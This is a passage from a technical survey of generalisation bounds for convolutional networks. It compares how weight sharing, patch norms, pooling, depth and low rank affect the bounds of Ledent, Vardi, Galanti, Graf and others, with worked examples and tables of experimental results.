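Dudley's method improves on this by combining covers at scales 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on. In the classes below, ln M grows roughly as 1/ε². The step at scale ε makes corrections of size about ε, so it contributes about ε × (1/ε)/√N = 1/√N at every scale. About log₂√N scales matter (eight for N = 50,000), so these bounds contain an extra factor of log N.

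### One data point for every image, patch and filter

Ledent and colleagues start from a result that Tong Zhang proved for linear predictors in 2002. If n data points have norm at most b and the weight vectors have norm at most a, then

ln(covering number at scale ε) ≤ (36a²b²/ε²) · log₂(8abn/ε + 6n + 1).

The cover has to be accurate on every data point, but n appears only inside the logarithm, so adding data points increases the bound only slightly. The proof therefore treats every combination of image, patch and filter as a separate data point.

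Suppose the layer has m filters with k weights each. The construction has three steps:

1. Join the filters end to end into one vector of mk weights.
2. For each image, patch and filter, make an input of length mk that contains the patch in the block belonging to that filter and zeros everywhere else.
3. The inner product of this input with the long weight vector is exactly the response of that filter to that patch.

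The layer is now a single linear predictor on N·P·m data points. Each data point has the norm of one patch, because the zeros add nothing. The weight vector contains each filter once, so its norm is the filter norm and not the norm of the large convolution matrix. If b₀ is the largest norm of any patch in any image, and a limits the combined norm of the filters, the result becomes

ln(covering number at scale ε) ≤ (36a²b₀²/ε²) · log₂( (8ab₀/ε + 7) · m·N·P ).

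With 50,000 images, 1,024 patches per image and 64 filters, there are 3.3 billion data points. If ab₀/ε = 10, the logarithm on the right is about 38, compared with about 22 for one patch per image and one filter. Multiplying the number of data points by 65,536 therefore makes the right-hand side 1.7 times as large, and the complexity term, which depends on its square root, 1.3 times as large.

The argument depends on weight sharing. With a separate filter at each of the P positions, the responses at each position would have to be covered independently. The logarithms of the P covering numbers would add, and the complexity term would grow by a factor of about √P. The bound for average pooling, by contrast, is the same with separate filters, as long as each satisfies the same norm limit.

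### The bound for a two-layer network

Ledent and colleagues apply this to a network with one convolutional layer, a rectifier and pooling, followed by a fully connected layer that gives each class a score. The margin on an image is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network within the limits in the table satisfies

test error ≤ share of training images with margin below γ + 3√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) ) + C·Q·ln N·√(log₂(N²D)) / √N,

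where C is a constant and

Q^(2/3) = [ b₀a₁ · max(1/b₁, √w·a_max/γ) ]^(2/3) + [ b₁a₂/γ ]^(2/3).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| b₀ | largest norm of any single patch of any image |
| a₁ | how far training moved the filters: the norm of each filter's change, added over the filters |
| a₂ | how far training moved the output weights, as one Euclidean norm |
| a_max | largest norm of the output weights of any one class |
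| b₁ | largest norm of the hidden layer's values on any training image |
| w | number of positions left after pooling |
| γ | required margin |
| D | a product of these limits with the number of hidden units or classes, which matters only through its logarithm |

The first bracket comes from the convolutional layer. Suppose the cover approximates every filter response to within ε. After pooling, w positions remain, so the hidden layer is off by at most √w·ε in Euclidean norm and a class score by at most a_max·√w·ε. Dividing by γ expresses this error relative to the margin. The alternative 1/b₁ appears because the proof also has to rule out new images on which the hidden values are much larger than b₁. The second bracket comes from the output layer, whose inputs have norm at most b₁.

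The powers of 2/3 come from splitting the permitted error between the two layers so that the total cover is as small as possible. If both brackets contain the same number T, Q is about 2.8T.

Because a₁ and a₂ are measured from the initial weights, Q is small if training hardly moves the network. The number of weights in each filter doesn't appear at all.

The constants are too large for the theorem to guarantee anything about an ordinary network. Ledent and colleagues give the constant as 1,536 in a more general version of the theorem. With that constant, N = 50,000, and 64 filters at 1,024 positions, the number multiplying Q is more than 400, so the bound is vacuous unless Q is below 1/400. The theorem is useful for showing which properties of the network and the images matter, and how strongly.

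### Three savings over a bound that ignores convolution

Ledent and colleagues compare their bound with one that Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky proved in 2017 for arbitrary weight matrices. The 2017 bound adds up the norms of the matrix's rows. In the running example with one filter, the matrix has 1,024 rows with the same nine weights, so the sum is 1,024 times the filter norm. The new bound replaces this sum with √w times the filter norm. If pooling over 2 by 2 blocks leaves w = 256 positions, the factor falls from 1,024 to 16.

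Counting each filter once accounts for a factor of √P = 32 in this 64-fold reduction, and pooling accounts for the remaining factor of 2. If every response is off by at most ε, the maximum or average of four responses is also off by at most ε. The output layer therefore receives 256 errors instead of 1,024, which removes a factor of √(P/w) = 2. If pooling covered the whole grid, this factor would be 32.

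The remaining saving is the only one that comes from locality. The older bound contains the norm of the whole image, while the new one contains the patch norm b₀. The size of the saving depends on the image. Ledent and colleagues describe it as removing another factor of √P, which is the best case and requires patches that do not overlap.

### How large is the largest patch?

In the running example, a uniformly bright image of norm R has pixels of value R/32, so every 3 by 3 patch has norm √9 × R/32 ≈ 0.094R. Using this patch norm instead of R makes the bound for the convolutional layer about 10.7 times smaller.

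If all the brightness is instead in one 3 by 3 block, with nine pixels of R/3 and black everywhere else, the patch that covers the block has norm R. This equals the norm of the whole image, so measuring patches gives no improvement. An image with uniform brightness on a 16 by 16 square and black elsewhere lies in between, with a largest patch norm of 0.19R.

An image of norm R has a root-mean-square patch norm of 0.094R, so its largest patch norm must be at least 0.094R. Where photographs fall between the two extremes depends on how unevenly brightness and contrast are spread across them.

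The same fact about patch norms produced the factor √(O/P) for average pooling, although that proof used the root-mean-square patch norm and this one uses the largest. We therefore can't multiply the two reductions. For uniformly bright images, their product would be a factor of 0.0088, but the Rademacher complexity of 3 by 3 filters with average pooling on such images is about 0.094·RM₁M₂/√N, so the resulting bound would be false.

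The earlier bound is also better for average pooling. It keeps the factor of 0.094 even if all the brightness is in one patch, because pooling dilutes the response to that patch.

Like R√(k/d) in the earlier bound, the patch norm need not grow with the number of pixels. Ledent and colleagues consider enlarging an image by turning every pixel into a 2 by 2 block and enlarging the filters and stride to match. With suitable rescaling, the network computes the same function, and the patch norm, the filter norms and this part of the bound stay the same, even though the filter now has 36 weights instead of nine.

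Ledent and colleagues tested the effect of input size on artificial sequences of the digits 0 to 3. Each sequence contained five of 20 fixed "signatures" of length 15, and the label depended on which class most of the five belonged to. The network had one convolutional layer with 50 filters, pooling over the whole sequence and an output layer. They divided each margin by a complexity measure, so a larger ratio means a better guarantee. The ratios were several orders of magnitude larger with their measure than with the older one. Changing the sequence length from 1,000 to 4,000 strongly affected the ratios under the older measure, but its effect under the new one was only mild to moderate, similar to its effect on test accuracy.

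These data are close to the best case for a patch norm. The network receives each digit as four numbers, one of them 1 and the rest 0, so every patch of a given length has the same norm. The longer sequences also contained more copies of each signature, which turned out to be necessary for training and may have made the task easier.

### Max pooling costs a logarithm

Vardi and colleagues use the same covering argument for a simpler network, with one filter and a fixed pooling step in place of output weights. Their proof treats the N·P patches as data points and covers the filter's responses to all of them. It then applies the rectifier and the pooling step to every list in the cover. Neither operation can increase the largest error, so the new lists cover the outputs of the network at the same scale. For a filter of norm at most M₂, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times

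M₂b₀ · log N · √(log(NP)) / √N.

This holds for average and max pooling alike. (Their theorem limits the spectral norm of the layer's matrix, but the proof uses only the filter norm.)

In an earlier example, a filter of norm 1 detected a pattern in one patch with a response of 1, and average pooling gave a complexity term of 6,144/√N. Max pooling leaves the response at 1, and with pixel values from 0 to 1 the patch norm is at most 3. Without constants and logarithms, the term would be 6/√N. For N = 50,000 and P = 1,024, however, the constants in the proof raise it to roughly 10,700/√N, which is higher than with average pooling. The result shows that the bound need not grow in proportion to P when a single patch matters, but it gives no useful guarantee in this example.

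The logarithm of P is not just a weakness of the proof. Vardi and colleagues show that for any P, b₀, M₂ and ε, there are inputs and patches for which a network with max pooling can shatter

¼ · (M₂b₀/ε)² · log₂P

points with margin ε. To shatter a set of points means that for every way of dividing them into two groups, some filter gives one group outputs at least 2ε higher than the other. The number of examples needed in the worst case grows at least in proportion to the number of points that the class can shatter.

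A small example with four patches shows the construction. Images A and B are each 3 by 3 pixels and black except for one pixel of brightness 1, which is in row 3, column 2 of image A and row 2, column 3 of image B. A 2 by 2 filter with one weight of 1 and three zeros copies one pixel from each patch as it moves through its four positions, and max pooling returns the brightest of the four copied pixels.

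| Position of the 1 in the filter | Pixels that the filter copies | Output for A | Output for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| top left | rows 1–2, columns 1–2 | 0 | 0 |
| bottom left | rows 2–3, columns 1–2 | 1 | 0 |
| top right | rows 1–2, columns 2–3 | 0 | 1 |
| bottom right | rows 2–3, columns 2–3 | 1 | 1 |

The four filters produce all four labellings of the two images. The same idea works on a grid with p dimensions and three entries along each. Patches with two entries along each dimension have P = 2^p positions, so p = log₂P. There are p images, and the bright entry of the i-th image has coordinate 3 in dimension i and coordinate 2 in all the others. Moving the single weight along dimension i changes whether the filter reaches the bright entry of the i-th image, without affecting the other images, so all 2^p labellings are possible.

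To obtain the factor (M₂b₀/ε)², the full proof adds one more dimension with (M₂b₀/2ε)² layers. Each layer has its own group of log₂P images and its own nonzero filter weight of 2ε/b₀, so the combined norm of these weights is M₂.

A photograph is very different from these inputs. With P = 1,024, the construction uses a ten-dimensional grid with 59,049 entries, and each patch contains 1,024 of them. Vardi and colleagues point out that their lower bound requires an input dimension at least on the order of the number of patches, and they leave open whether smaller bounds hold when the dimension is limited. In any case, going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 positions multiplies the number of patches by 49 but log₂P by only about 1.6.

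### Patches as points in a feature space

A bound can use transformed patches instead of raw ones. *Convexified Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Liang and Wainwright, 2016) transforms the patches to make training a two-layer convolutional network a convex problem, so that training can't get stuck in a local minimum that isn't the best solution.

They first leave out the non-linear function. Write the patches of an image as the rows of a matrix Z(x), which is 1,024 by 9 in the running example. With filters w_c and output weights u_c, the network multiplies each entry of Z(x) by a matching entry of the matrix

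A = Σ_c w_c u_cᵀ

and adds up the products. Each column of A is the combined filter that acts at one position. With a single shared filter, all columns are multiples of the same nine numbers, so A has rank 1. With r shared filters the rank is at most r, which is how weight sharing appears in this description. (For raw 3 by 3 patches the rank can't exceed 9 anyway, so the restriction has no effect once there are nine filters.)

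Limiting the rank of A does not give a convex problem, so Zhang, Liang and Wainwright limit its nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. This norm equals ‖w‖‖u‖ for one filter and is at most M₁M₂ for several.

The non-linear function returns through a change of features. Suppose it is the square. Then ⟨w, z⟩² is a sum of products of pairs of pixels, each with its own weight, so it is linear in those products. A 3 by 3 patch has 81 of them. The same works for smoother functions in general if the features include products of every order, with smaller weights for higher orders. The list of features is infinite, but training needs only the inner products between transformed patches, and a kernel function gives these directly. One of the kernels in the paper is

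K(z, z′) = 1 / (2 − ⟨z, z′⟩),

for patches of norm at most 1. The transformed filter has a larger norm than the original. For the square it grows as ‖w‖², and for a smoothed version of the rectifier it grows exponentially in ‖w‖². The rectifier itself is not smooth enough for the theory.

If T limits the nuclear norm of the transformed weight matrix, the Rademacher complexity is at most a constant times

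T · √( log(NP) · E‖K(X)‖₂ ) / √N.

K(X) is the P by P matrix of kernel values between the patches of one image, ‖·‖₂ is the spectral norm, and E is the average over images. The proof follows the calculation for linear predictors, with matrices in place of vectors. The best weight matrix of limited nuclear norm aligns with the top singular vectors of the randomly signed sum of patch matrices. The largest singular value of that sum grows as √N, up to a logarithmic factor.

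The spectral norm depends on how similar the patches of an image are. For raw patches, √‖K(X)‖₂ is the largest norm that the layer's responses can have with a filter of norm 1. In the running example, it is 3R for a uniformly bright image and R for a single bright pixel, whereas b₀ is larger for the single pixel. The patches of a uniform image have small norms, but they are identical, so one filter can respond to all of them, and separate output weights at each position can add up the responses.

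Zhang, Liang and Wainwright compare their bound with one for a network without weight sharing, which has √P in place of √‖K(X)‖₂. They conclude that weight sharing can reduce the number of examples by a factor of up to P, though they note that comparing upper bounds is not rigorous. For the kernel above, the possible reduction is much smaller. The inner product of two patches is at least −1, so every kernel value is at least 1/3 and the spectral norm of K(X) is at least P/3. Weight sharing can then reduce the number of examples in the bound by a factor of at most 3, before counting the extra logarithm. This limit arises because all patches have a constant feature in common. If the non-linear function is zero at zero, one can drop that feature, and the reduction can be larger for images with dissimilar patches.

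Because average pooling is linear, this method can handle it by averaging the transformed patches before applying the weights, but it cannot handle max pooling. In return for this restriction, the guarantee covers the classifier that training finds. Its expected loss on new images exceeds that of the best two-layer convolutional network within the norm limits by at most the complexity term.

In experiments from 2016, the convex version of a network with one convolutional layer had a test error of 23.6% on CIFAR-10, against 34.1% for an ordinary network of the same depth. With three convolutional layers, where the guarantee no longer applies, the convex version had an error of 19.6% and the ordinary network 21.5%. The experiments used a Gaussian kernel. With that kernel, the theory covers polynomial and sine activation functions but not the rectifier used in the ordinary networks.

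The nuclear norm made little difference. On a difficult set of rotated digits with image backgrounds, replacing it with the Frobenius norm raised the error of a network with two convolutional layers from 30.2% to 30.7%. Replacing the kernel with a linear one, so that the filters acted on the patches without a non-linear transformation, raised the error to 38.5%.

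## Do the savings survive in deep networks?

Local filters also lower the complexity term of deep networks, and in one type of bound the reductions from each layer multiply. But the bounds also grow with depth, and for ordinary image networks they are usually vacuous. Both the rate of growth and how much locality slows it depend on the method of proof.

### Peeling off one layer at a time

Peeling bounds the complexity of a network in terms of the complexity of the same network without its top layer. The step is repeated until only the input is left. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro developed the method for neural networks in 2015.

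In a fully connected network with rectifiers, let f(x) be the output of the lower layers and W the matrix of the next layer, with Frobenius norm at most M. The proof requires a bound on the length of the randomly signed sum Σ σᵢ s(W f(xᵢ)), where s is the rectifier.

1. As with several filters in a single layer, the norms of the rows of W come out in front of the rectifier, and the worst case puts the whole limit M on one row.
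2. The contraction lemma removes the rectifier. This costs a factor of 2, because the signed sum can be large in either direction.
3. The remaining expression is ⟨w, Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ)⟩ with ‖w‖ ≤ M, which is at most M times the length of Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ).

Each layer therefore contributes a factor of 2M. At the input, the signed sum of the images has an average length of at most R√N, so the complexity is at most about 2^L × (product of the norms) × R/√N.

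In 2018, Golowich, Rakhlin and Shamir reduced the factor of 2^L to 1 + √(2L ln 2), which for ten layers is 4.7 instead of 1,024. They peeled the exponential of the signed sum and took a logarithm at the end, which turns the L factors of 2 into the sum L ln 2.

This bound is valid for convolutional networks but loose. The matrix of a layer with P positions has √P times the norm of its filter, and peeling multiplies the norms of all the layers together. In the running example, √P is 32, so ten layers with filters of norm 1 give a product of 32¹⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

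### Using the number of connections

Galanti, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks*, changed the peeling step to take account of the small number of inputs that each unit reads. Suppose a unit reads k positions in the layer below. The squared length of the signed sum over its inputs is then a sum of k terms, one per position, so it is at most k times the largest term. The proof continues with the position that has the largest term and ignores the others. Each layer contributes √k times the norm of a filter, and at the bottom only one pixel position is left. For a network with a single output, the result is

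Rad ≤ (ρ/√N) · (1 + √(2L ln(2k_max))) · √(k₁k₂⋯k_L) · q.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| ρ | product of the filter norms of all layers, with each shared filter counted once |
| k₁, …, k_L | number of positions that a filter in each layer reads (9 for a 3 by 3 filter, whatever the number of channels) |
| k_max | largest of these numbers |
| q | root-mean-square size of a pixel over the training images, at the position where this is largest |

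The last quantity, q, can be much smaller than the largest patch norm b₀ from the previous section. If every image has one bright pixel of value R, b₀ equals R wherever that pixel is, but q is only about R/32 if the pixel is equally likely to be anywhere.

The proof still holds if every position has its own filter, but ρ then uses the largest filter norm in each layer. A filter's inputs don't have to be neighbours either, so the bound is the same whether filters read nine scattered pixels or nine neighbouring ones. Galanti and colleagues conclude that the sparsity of the connections, and not weight sharing, is the critical component in the success of such networks. The theorem does not establish this, because two architectures with the same upper bound can need different numbers of examples.

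### A binary tree with ten layers

The best case for the bound is a network in which each unit takes two neighbouring values as input and no two units share an input. For a row of 1,024 pixels, the layers have 512, 256, 128 units and so on, until the tenth layer has a single output.

The older bound uses the norms of the matrices, which exceed the filter norms by factors of √512, √256 and so on. These factors multiply to 2^22.5, or about 5.9 million. In the new bound, the kernel sizes contribute a factor of √(2¹⁰) = 32. If all pixels are about equally bright, q is R/32, which cancels the 32 and leaves ρR/√N times the logarithmic factor. The logarithmic factor rises slightly, from 4.7 to 6.3. If the same pixel contains all the brightness in every image, q equals R and the new bound is 32 times larger, but this factor of 32 is still about 185,000 times smaller than the 5.9 million in the older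 bound.

The gain of 5.9 million mostly reflects how badly the older bound handles repeated filters. A fully connected network whose matrices have norm 1 has about the same bound as a tree whose filters have norm 1. The new result shows that the tree can apply its filter hundreds of times per layer without increasing the bound.

### Ten layers of overlapping patches

The result is much worse for ordinary convolutional layers, whose patches overlap. The product k₁k₂⋯k_L is the number of paths from the output back to the input. The tree has 1,024 paths, one for each pixel. Ten layers of 3 by 3 filters with stride 1 have 9¹⁰ paths, or about 3.5 billion, although these lead to only 21 by 21 = 441 different pixels. The square root of 9¹⁰ is 59,049, so with evenly bright images the result is 59,049 × R/32, or about 1,845R, compared with R for the tree.

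This growth by a factor of 3 per layer is unavoidable for a bound that limits only the filter norms. A 3 by 3 filter with nine weights of 1/3 has norm 1 and triples the brightness of a uniformly grey image. After ten such layers, every output is 59,049 times as large as the input pixels, or 1,845R. By the earlier argument for uniformly bright images, the complexity of the class is therefore about 1,845R/√N.

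The bound contains the same factor even for filters that amplify nothing, such as one with a single weight of 1. Multiple channels make this problem worse. A layer that passes on 64 channels unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a filter norm of √64 = 8, so ten such layers contribute a factor of 8¹⁰, about a billion.

Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025) raise this objection to peeling bounds in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*. If every matrix has r singular values equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, the number of examples the fully connected bound requires grows as r^L. They add that Galanti and colleagues' bound depends exponentially on depth unless each filter covers only one position. Galanti, Xu and colleagues accept this in *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Sparse Neural Networks*, the later conference version of their paper, and expect the bound to be reasonable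 only if the depth grows with the logarithm of the input dimension, as it does in the tree.

Extending a one-layer bound to several layers can also make it depend on image size. Behboodi and Cesa's bound for one layer with average pooling does not depend on the number of transformations in the group (for ordinary convolutions, the number of shifts, which grows with image size), but their extension to several layers does.

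Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022) point out in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks* that peeling also requires the non-linear function to act on each number separately, which rules out max pooling between layers.

### Counting the weights

Long and Sedghi avoided the exponential growth in *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2020) by returning to the number of weights. Let W be this number, with each shared filter counted once, let s_l limit the spectral norm of layer l, and let γ be the margin. As Ledent and colleagues describe the result, the complexity term is roughly a constant times

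√( W · (s₁ + … + s_L + ln(1/γ)) / N ).

The proof covers the space of weights with a fine grid. A small change in the weights changes the output by at most the size of the change times a product of terms like 1 + s_l, so the grid must be finer by the same factor. The number of grid points is about (product/ε)^W, where ε is the permitted error in the output. Taking the logarithm gives a factor of W and turns the product, which dominates the peeling bound, into a sum over the layers. The terms in this sum are like ln(1 + s_l), which is at most s_l.

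The disadvantage is the factor W, which stays the same however small the weights are. Galanti and colleagues give the example of ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 23 million weights. With 50,000 training images, √(W/N) is about 21, and this factor alone makes the bound vacuous.

Locality still lowers this bound by the same factor as for one layer with average pooling. A layer with 64 input and 64 output channels has 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 weights with 3 by 3 filters and 4,194,304 with 32 by 32 filters. The ratio is 9/1,024, and the factor is its square root, 0.094. It stays the same at any depth if all layers are alike.

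Lin and Zhang (2019) covered each layer separately by counting its weights, then joined the covers. Ledent and colleagues criticise the resulting bound for having the drawbacks of both weight counting and layer-by-layer arguments, since it depends on the number of weights in each layer and on the spectral norms of the later layers.

### Patch norms at every layer

The covering argument for two layers, which treated each patch as a data point, also extends to deeper networks. In the version by Ledent and colleagues, the complexity term is Q/√N up to logarithms, with

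Q^(2/3) = T₁^(2/3) + T₂^(2/3) + … + T_L^(2/3).

In its simplest form, the term T_l for a convolutional layer is a product of four quantities:

- the largest norm of any patch that layer l reads, over all training images
- the distance that training moved the filters of layer l
- √w_l, where w_l is the number of positions left after pooling
- the most that the later layers can stretch an error, divided by the margin γ

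The last quantity is at most the product of the later layers' spectral norms. The full theorem also depends on how errors grow relative to the values in each intermediate layer. If all spectral norms are 1 and the ten terms are equal, Q is only 10^1.5, or about 32, times a single term. With spectral norms of 2, however, the stretch after the first of ten layers can reach 2⁹ = 512, so depth does little harm to this bound only if the layers do not amplify their inputs.

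With 3 by 3 filters on a 32 by 32 grid, locality can multiply the patch norm in each term by as little as 0.094. Because the terms are added, these reductions do not multiply, and the whole sum shrinks by at most the same factor. Graf and colleagues point out that the number of positions re-enters the bound through the later layers. Without pooling, √w_l is 32, and 32 × 0.094 = 3, which is again the square root of the kernel size. It appears only once in each term, whereas the peeling bound includes it as a factor for every layer.

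Either this bound or the peeling bound can be smaller, depending on the network. In the tree, which has one channel and no overlap, each layer's spectral norm equals its filter norm, so the peeling bound is smaller by a factor of about L if training starts from zero weights. With many channels, the peeling bound is usually larger, because a layer that passes on 64 channels unchanged has a spectral norm of 1 but a filter norm of 8.

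Ledent and colleagues also give a version of the bound that uses how much the trained network amplifies errors near the training images, instead of the worst case over all inputs. This amplification can be far smaller than the product of spectral norms. But the bound also gets looser as any rectifier gets closer to switching on or off, and with many images and units, some will come very close.

### Layers of low rank

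The bound of Ledent, Alves and Lei uses another property of trained networks, which is that training with weight decay tends to make the layers of deep networks approximately low in rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values.

The reason is clearest in a network without rectifiers, where the layers multiply to a single matrix A. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared norms of all L layers. Among all weights that produce a given A, the smallest penalty is L times the sum of σ^(2/L) over the singular values σ of A. For L = 10, one singular value of 1 adds 1 to the sum over σ, while ten singular values of 0.1 add 6.3. Weight decay in a deep network therefore favours a few large singular values over many small ones.

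The proof splits the singular values of each layer at a threshold. The few values above it form a low-rank matrix, which has few free parameters, so the proof counts those parameters. The values below it form a matrix with a small norm, which the proof handles with a norm-based argument. The threshold can differ between layers, and one can choose it after training.

If a layer's weight matrix has exactly low rank, its weight count changes from channels × patch entries to (channels + patch entries) × rank. A layer with 64 channels and 3 by 3 filters has patches of 576 entries. With rank 5, its 36,864 weights count as 640 × 5 = 3,200. There is no saving at ranks above 57. Ledent, Alves and Lei note that smaller networks and layers do not always have low rank.

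The next table compares the four methods on ten identical layers with 64 channels on a 32 by 32 grid, with N = 50,000. It leaves out constants, logarithms and weight norms, and assumes evenly spread values in every layer.

| Bound | Quantity compared | 32 by 32 filters | 3 by 3 filters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and colleagues | √(product of kernel sizes) | 10¹⁵ | 59,049 | 5 × 10⁻¹¹ |
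| Long and Sedghi | √(weights/N) | 29 | 2.7 | 0.094 |
| Ledent and colleagues | patch norm (R = norm of a layer's input) | R | 0.094R | 0.094 |
| Ledent, Alves and Lei, rank 5 | √(L × reduced weight count/N) | 26 | 2.5 | 0.099 |

Locality gives a saving in all four rows. In the peeling bound, each layer contributes a factor of 0.094, so the total saving is 0.094 to the tenth power. But the comparison at equal norms also becomes less meaningful with depth, because each layer multiplies the range of scores on uniformly bright images by 0.094 too. As with one layer, the larger weights needed to restore those scores would completely cancel the saving.

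In the two rows based on weight counts, locality lowers the bounds about tenfold, but the values for 3 by 3 filters are still above 1, so these bounds are vacuous at this number of examples.

### The peeling bound on trained networks

Galanti and colleagues measured ρ/√N for two networks trained on two classes of CIFAR-5m, which contains six million synthetic images in the style of CIFAR-10. Both networks had four convolutional layers with 3 by 3 filters and stride 2, followed by one fully connected layer in the first network and two in the second. During training, they fixed the norm of every layer except the last and used weight decay to limit the norm of the last. The gaps are in percentage points.

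| Training examples | ρ/√N, 5 layers | Gap, 5 layers | ρ/√N, 6 layers | Gap, 6 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.45 | 18.2 | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| 5,000 | 0.97 | 1.9 | 4.2 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 0.68 | 1.3 | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 80,000 | 0.23 | 0.4 | 0.92 | 0.4 |
| 182,394 | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.61 | 0.2 |

ρ/√N falls below 1 by 5,000 examples for the five-layer network, but only at 80,000 for the six-layer network. The product ρ hardly changed with the number of examples (in the five-layer network, it stayed between 64 and 72 from 2,000 examples onwards), so ρ/√N falls almost entirely because √N grows.

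The comparison between the two networks is less favourable to the theory. At 10,000 examples, ρ/√N was more than four times as large for the six-layer network, but the gaps were nearly equal and the six-layer network had the lower test error (3.2% against 4.8%).

A value of ρ/√N below 1 also does not guarantee that the bound is below 1, because the bound has other factors. In the five-layer network, the kernels cover nine positions in each of the first four layers and 25 in the last. These kernel sizes contribute a factor of √(9⁴ × 25) = 405, and the logarithmic factor is about 7, so together they multiply ρ/√N by roughly 2,900. Even with 182,394 examples, the bound stays above 1 unless the typical pixel size q is below about 0.002.

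The conference version reports the complete bound for networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For networks with three convolutional layers of 2 by 2 filters, Galanti and colleagues found a value close to 1, far below the other bounds they tested. However, this version of the theorem leaves out the number of positions the last layer reads, which the preprint includes.

The theorem is false without this factor. Suppose every image is uniformly bright with norm R, a hidden layer of 1 by 1 filters copies the pixels, and the output layer gives all 1,024 positions a weight of 1/32 or all of them −1/32. All weight norms are 1 and the score is R or −R, so the complexity is about 0.8R/√N, but the theorem would limit it to about 0.1R/√N. The error is in the first step of the proof, which replaces a sum over positions with its largest term. In the three-layer MNIST network, the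 last layer reads 25 by 25 positions, so restoring the factor makes the bound at least 25 times larger.

The bound also grows with depth, while the measured generalisation gap shrinks. In the preprint's MNIST experiments, deeper networks had smaller gaps and generally a smaller ρ/√N. But in the conference version the complete bound grew exponentially with depth, because each extra layer of 2 by 2 filters contributes a factor of 2 through the kernel sizes.

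### How much of the norm does a network need?

A trained network can have large norms even if the task does not require them. Graf and colleagues tested this by limiting the norms during training and looking for the tightest limits that did not raise the test error. They used a ResNet18, a network with shortcuts that skip over layers, and removed its batch normalisation so that their theory would apply. After every 15 training steps, they moved the weights back within two limits, one on how much each layer could stretch its input and one on how far its filters could move from their initial values.

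They then computed two upper bounds on the Rademacher complexity, one depending mainly on norms and the other on the number of weights.

| Data and training | Test error | Gap | Norm-based bound | Weight-count bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, no limits | 24% | 24 points | 1.0 × 10¹⁰ | 880 |
| CIFAR-10, with limits | 21% | 15 points | 1.8 × 10⁸ | 780 |
| CIFAR-100, no limits | 54% | 54 points | 1.7 × 10¹¹ | 930 |
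| CIFAR-100, with limits | 52% | 16 points | 2.6 × 10⁸ | 790 |
| Tiny ImageNet, no limits | 62% | 62 points | 4.5 × 10¹³ | 1,100 |
| Tiny ImageNet, with limits | 62% | 21 points | 8.9 × 10⁸ | 890 |

The limits lowered the norm-based bound by a factor of 56 on CIFAR-10 and about 50,000 on Tiny ImageNet, a harder task with 200 classes, without raising test error on either. The unrestricted networks therefore did not need most of their norm to reach the same accuracy.

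All the bounds in the table are vacuous, since the complexity of a loss between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. The weight-count bound is at least 200,000 times smaller than the norm-based bound but barely changes with the limits, whereas the norm-based bound changes in the same direction as the gap. The gap is smaller partly because the restricted networks no longer fit the training data perfectly (their training error on CIFAR-10 was 6%). The experiment did not vary filter size, so it is evidence about norms but not about locality.

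### Objections to norm-based bounds

In 2020, Jiang and colleagues compared many complexity measures in a large experiment. Galanti and colleagues report that norm-based bounds were extremely loose and negatively correlated with test error in that experiment, so networks with larger bounds tended to make fewer mistakes. If this held in general, norms would be misleading even as a rough guide.

Galanti and colleagues reply that the result may come from the training loss. Jiang and colleagues used cross-entropy, which keeps falling as the scores of the correct classes grow. Once a network fits its training set, increasing its weights is enough to lower this loss further. The squared loss has a fixed target for each score, so growing the weights doesn't keep lowering it. Galanti and colleagues trained networks with the squared loss, weight normalisation and weight decay, and found that stronger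 weight decay reduced both their bound and the gap.

The reply works better for raw norms than for complete bounds. If all the weights of a rectifier network grow in proportion, the margins grow by the same factor as ρ, so a bound that divides ρ by the margin does not change. Growing weights can explain a misleading correlation in such a bound only if they increase ρ faster than the margins.

Nagarajan and Kolter raised a more general objection in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019). They observed that the norms of trained networks can increase with the number of training examples, fast enough that published bounds grow when they should shrink. They also gave an example in which every bound that covers a whole class of classifiers fails, even if the class contains only those that training typically produces.

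In the example, each input consists of a weak signal that reveals the label and random noise in very many dimensions. A linear classifier trained with one gradient step adds up the training inputs, each multiplied by its label. It is almost always right on new inputs, because their noise is nearly perpendicular to the noise in the training set, so the signal determines the prediction. But if the noise in every training input is reversed, the classifier gets all of these inputs wrong, because its weights contain their original noise and the reversed noise therefore outweighs the signal.

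The reversed set is just as likely as the original. A bound for the whole class must therefore also hold when the classifier trained on the original set is evaluated on the reversed one, so it must allow a gap of nearly 100%. Galanti and colleagues stress that their own bound depends on the norm of each trained network and need not be vacuous for the class as a whole. That answers the objection from random labels, but it does not help here, because the classifiers trained on different samples all have nearly the same norm. The example does not show that image networks behave this way. Whether they do depends on how much of the noise in their training images they store in their weights.

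Some bounds for practical networks are not vacuous. Ledent, Alves and Lei list the main techniques behind these bounds, including compressing the trained network, using part of the data to choose a starting point for the bound, and optimising the bound itself. None of these requires local filters, although a network with fewer weights may be easier to compress. Their own bound for convolutional networks combines weight sharing, patch norms and low rank. They state that it is vacuous for large networks without aggressive optimisation of this kind.

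## Why do patches of natural images make overfitting harder?

Small patches of natural images tend to look alike, so a filter that responds to a patch in one training image usually responds to patches in many others. This makes it hard for a single filter to store the label of a single image. In *Does Sparse Connectivity Improve Generalization?*, Liang, Singh and colleagues (2026) prove theorems based on this idea for networks with one hidden layer. While the bounds in the previous sections limit the norms of the weights, they start from a limit that gradient descent itself imposes, and show that its strength depends on how the training patches are distributed.

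### The edge of stability

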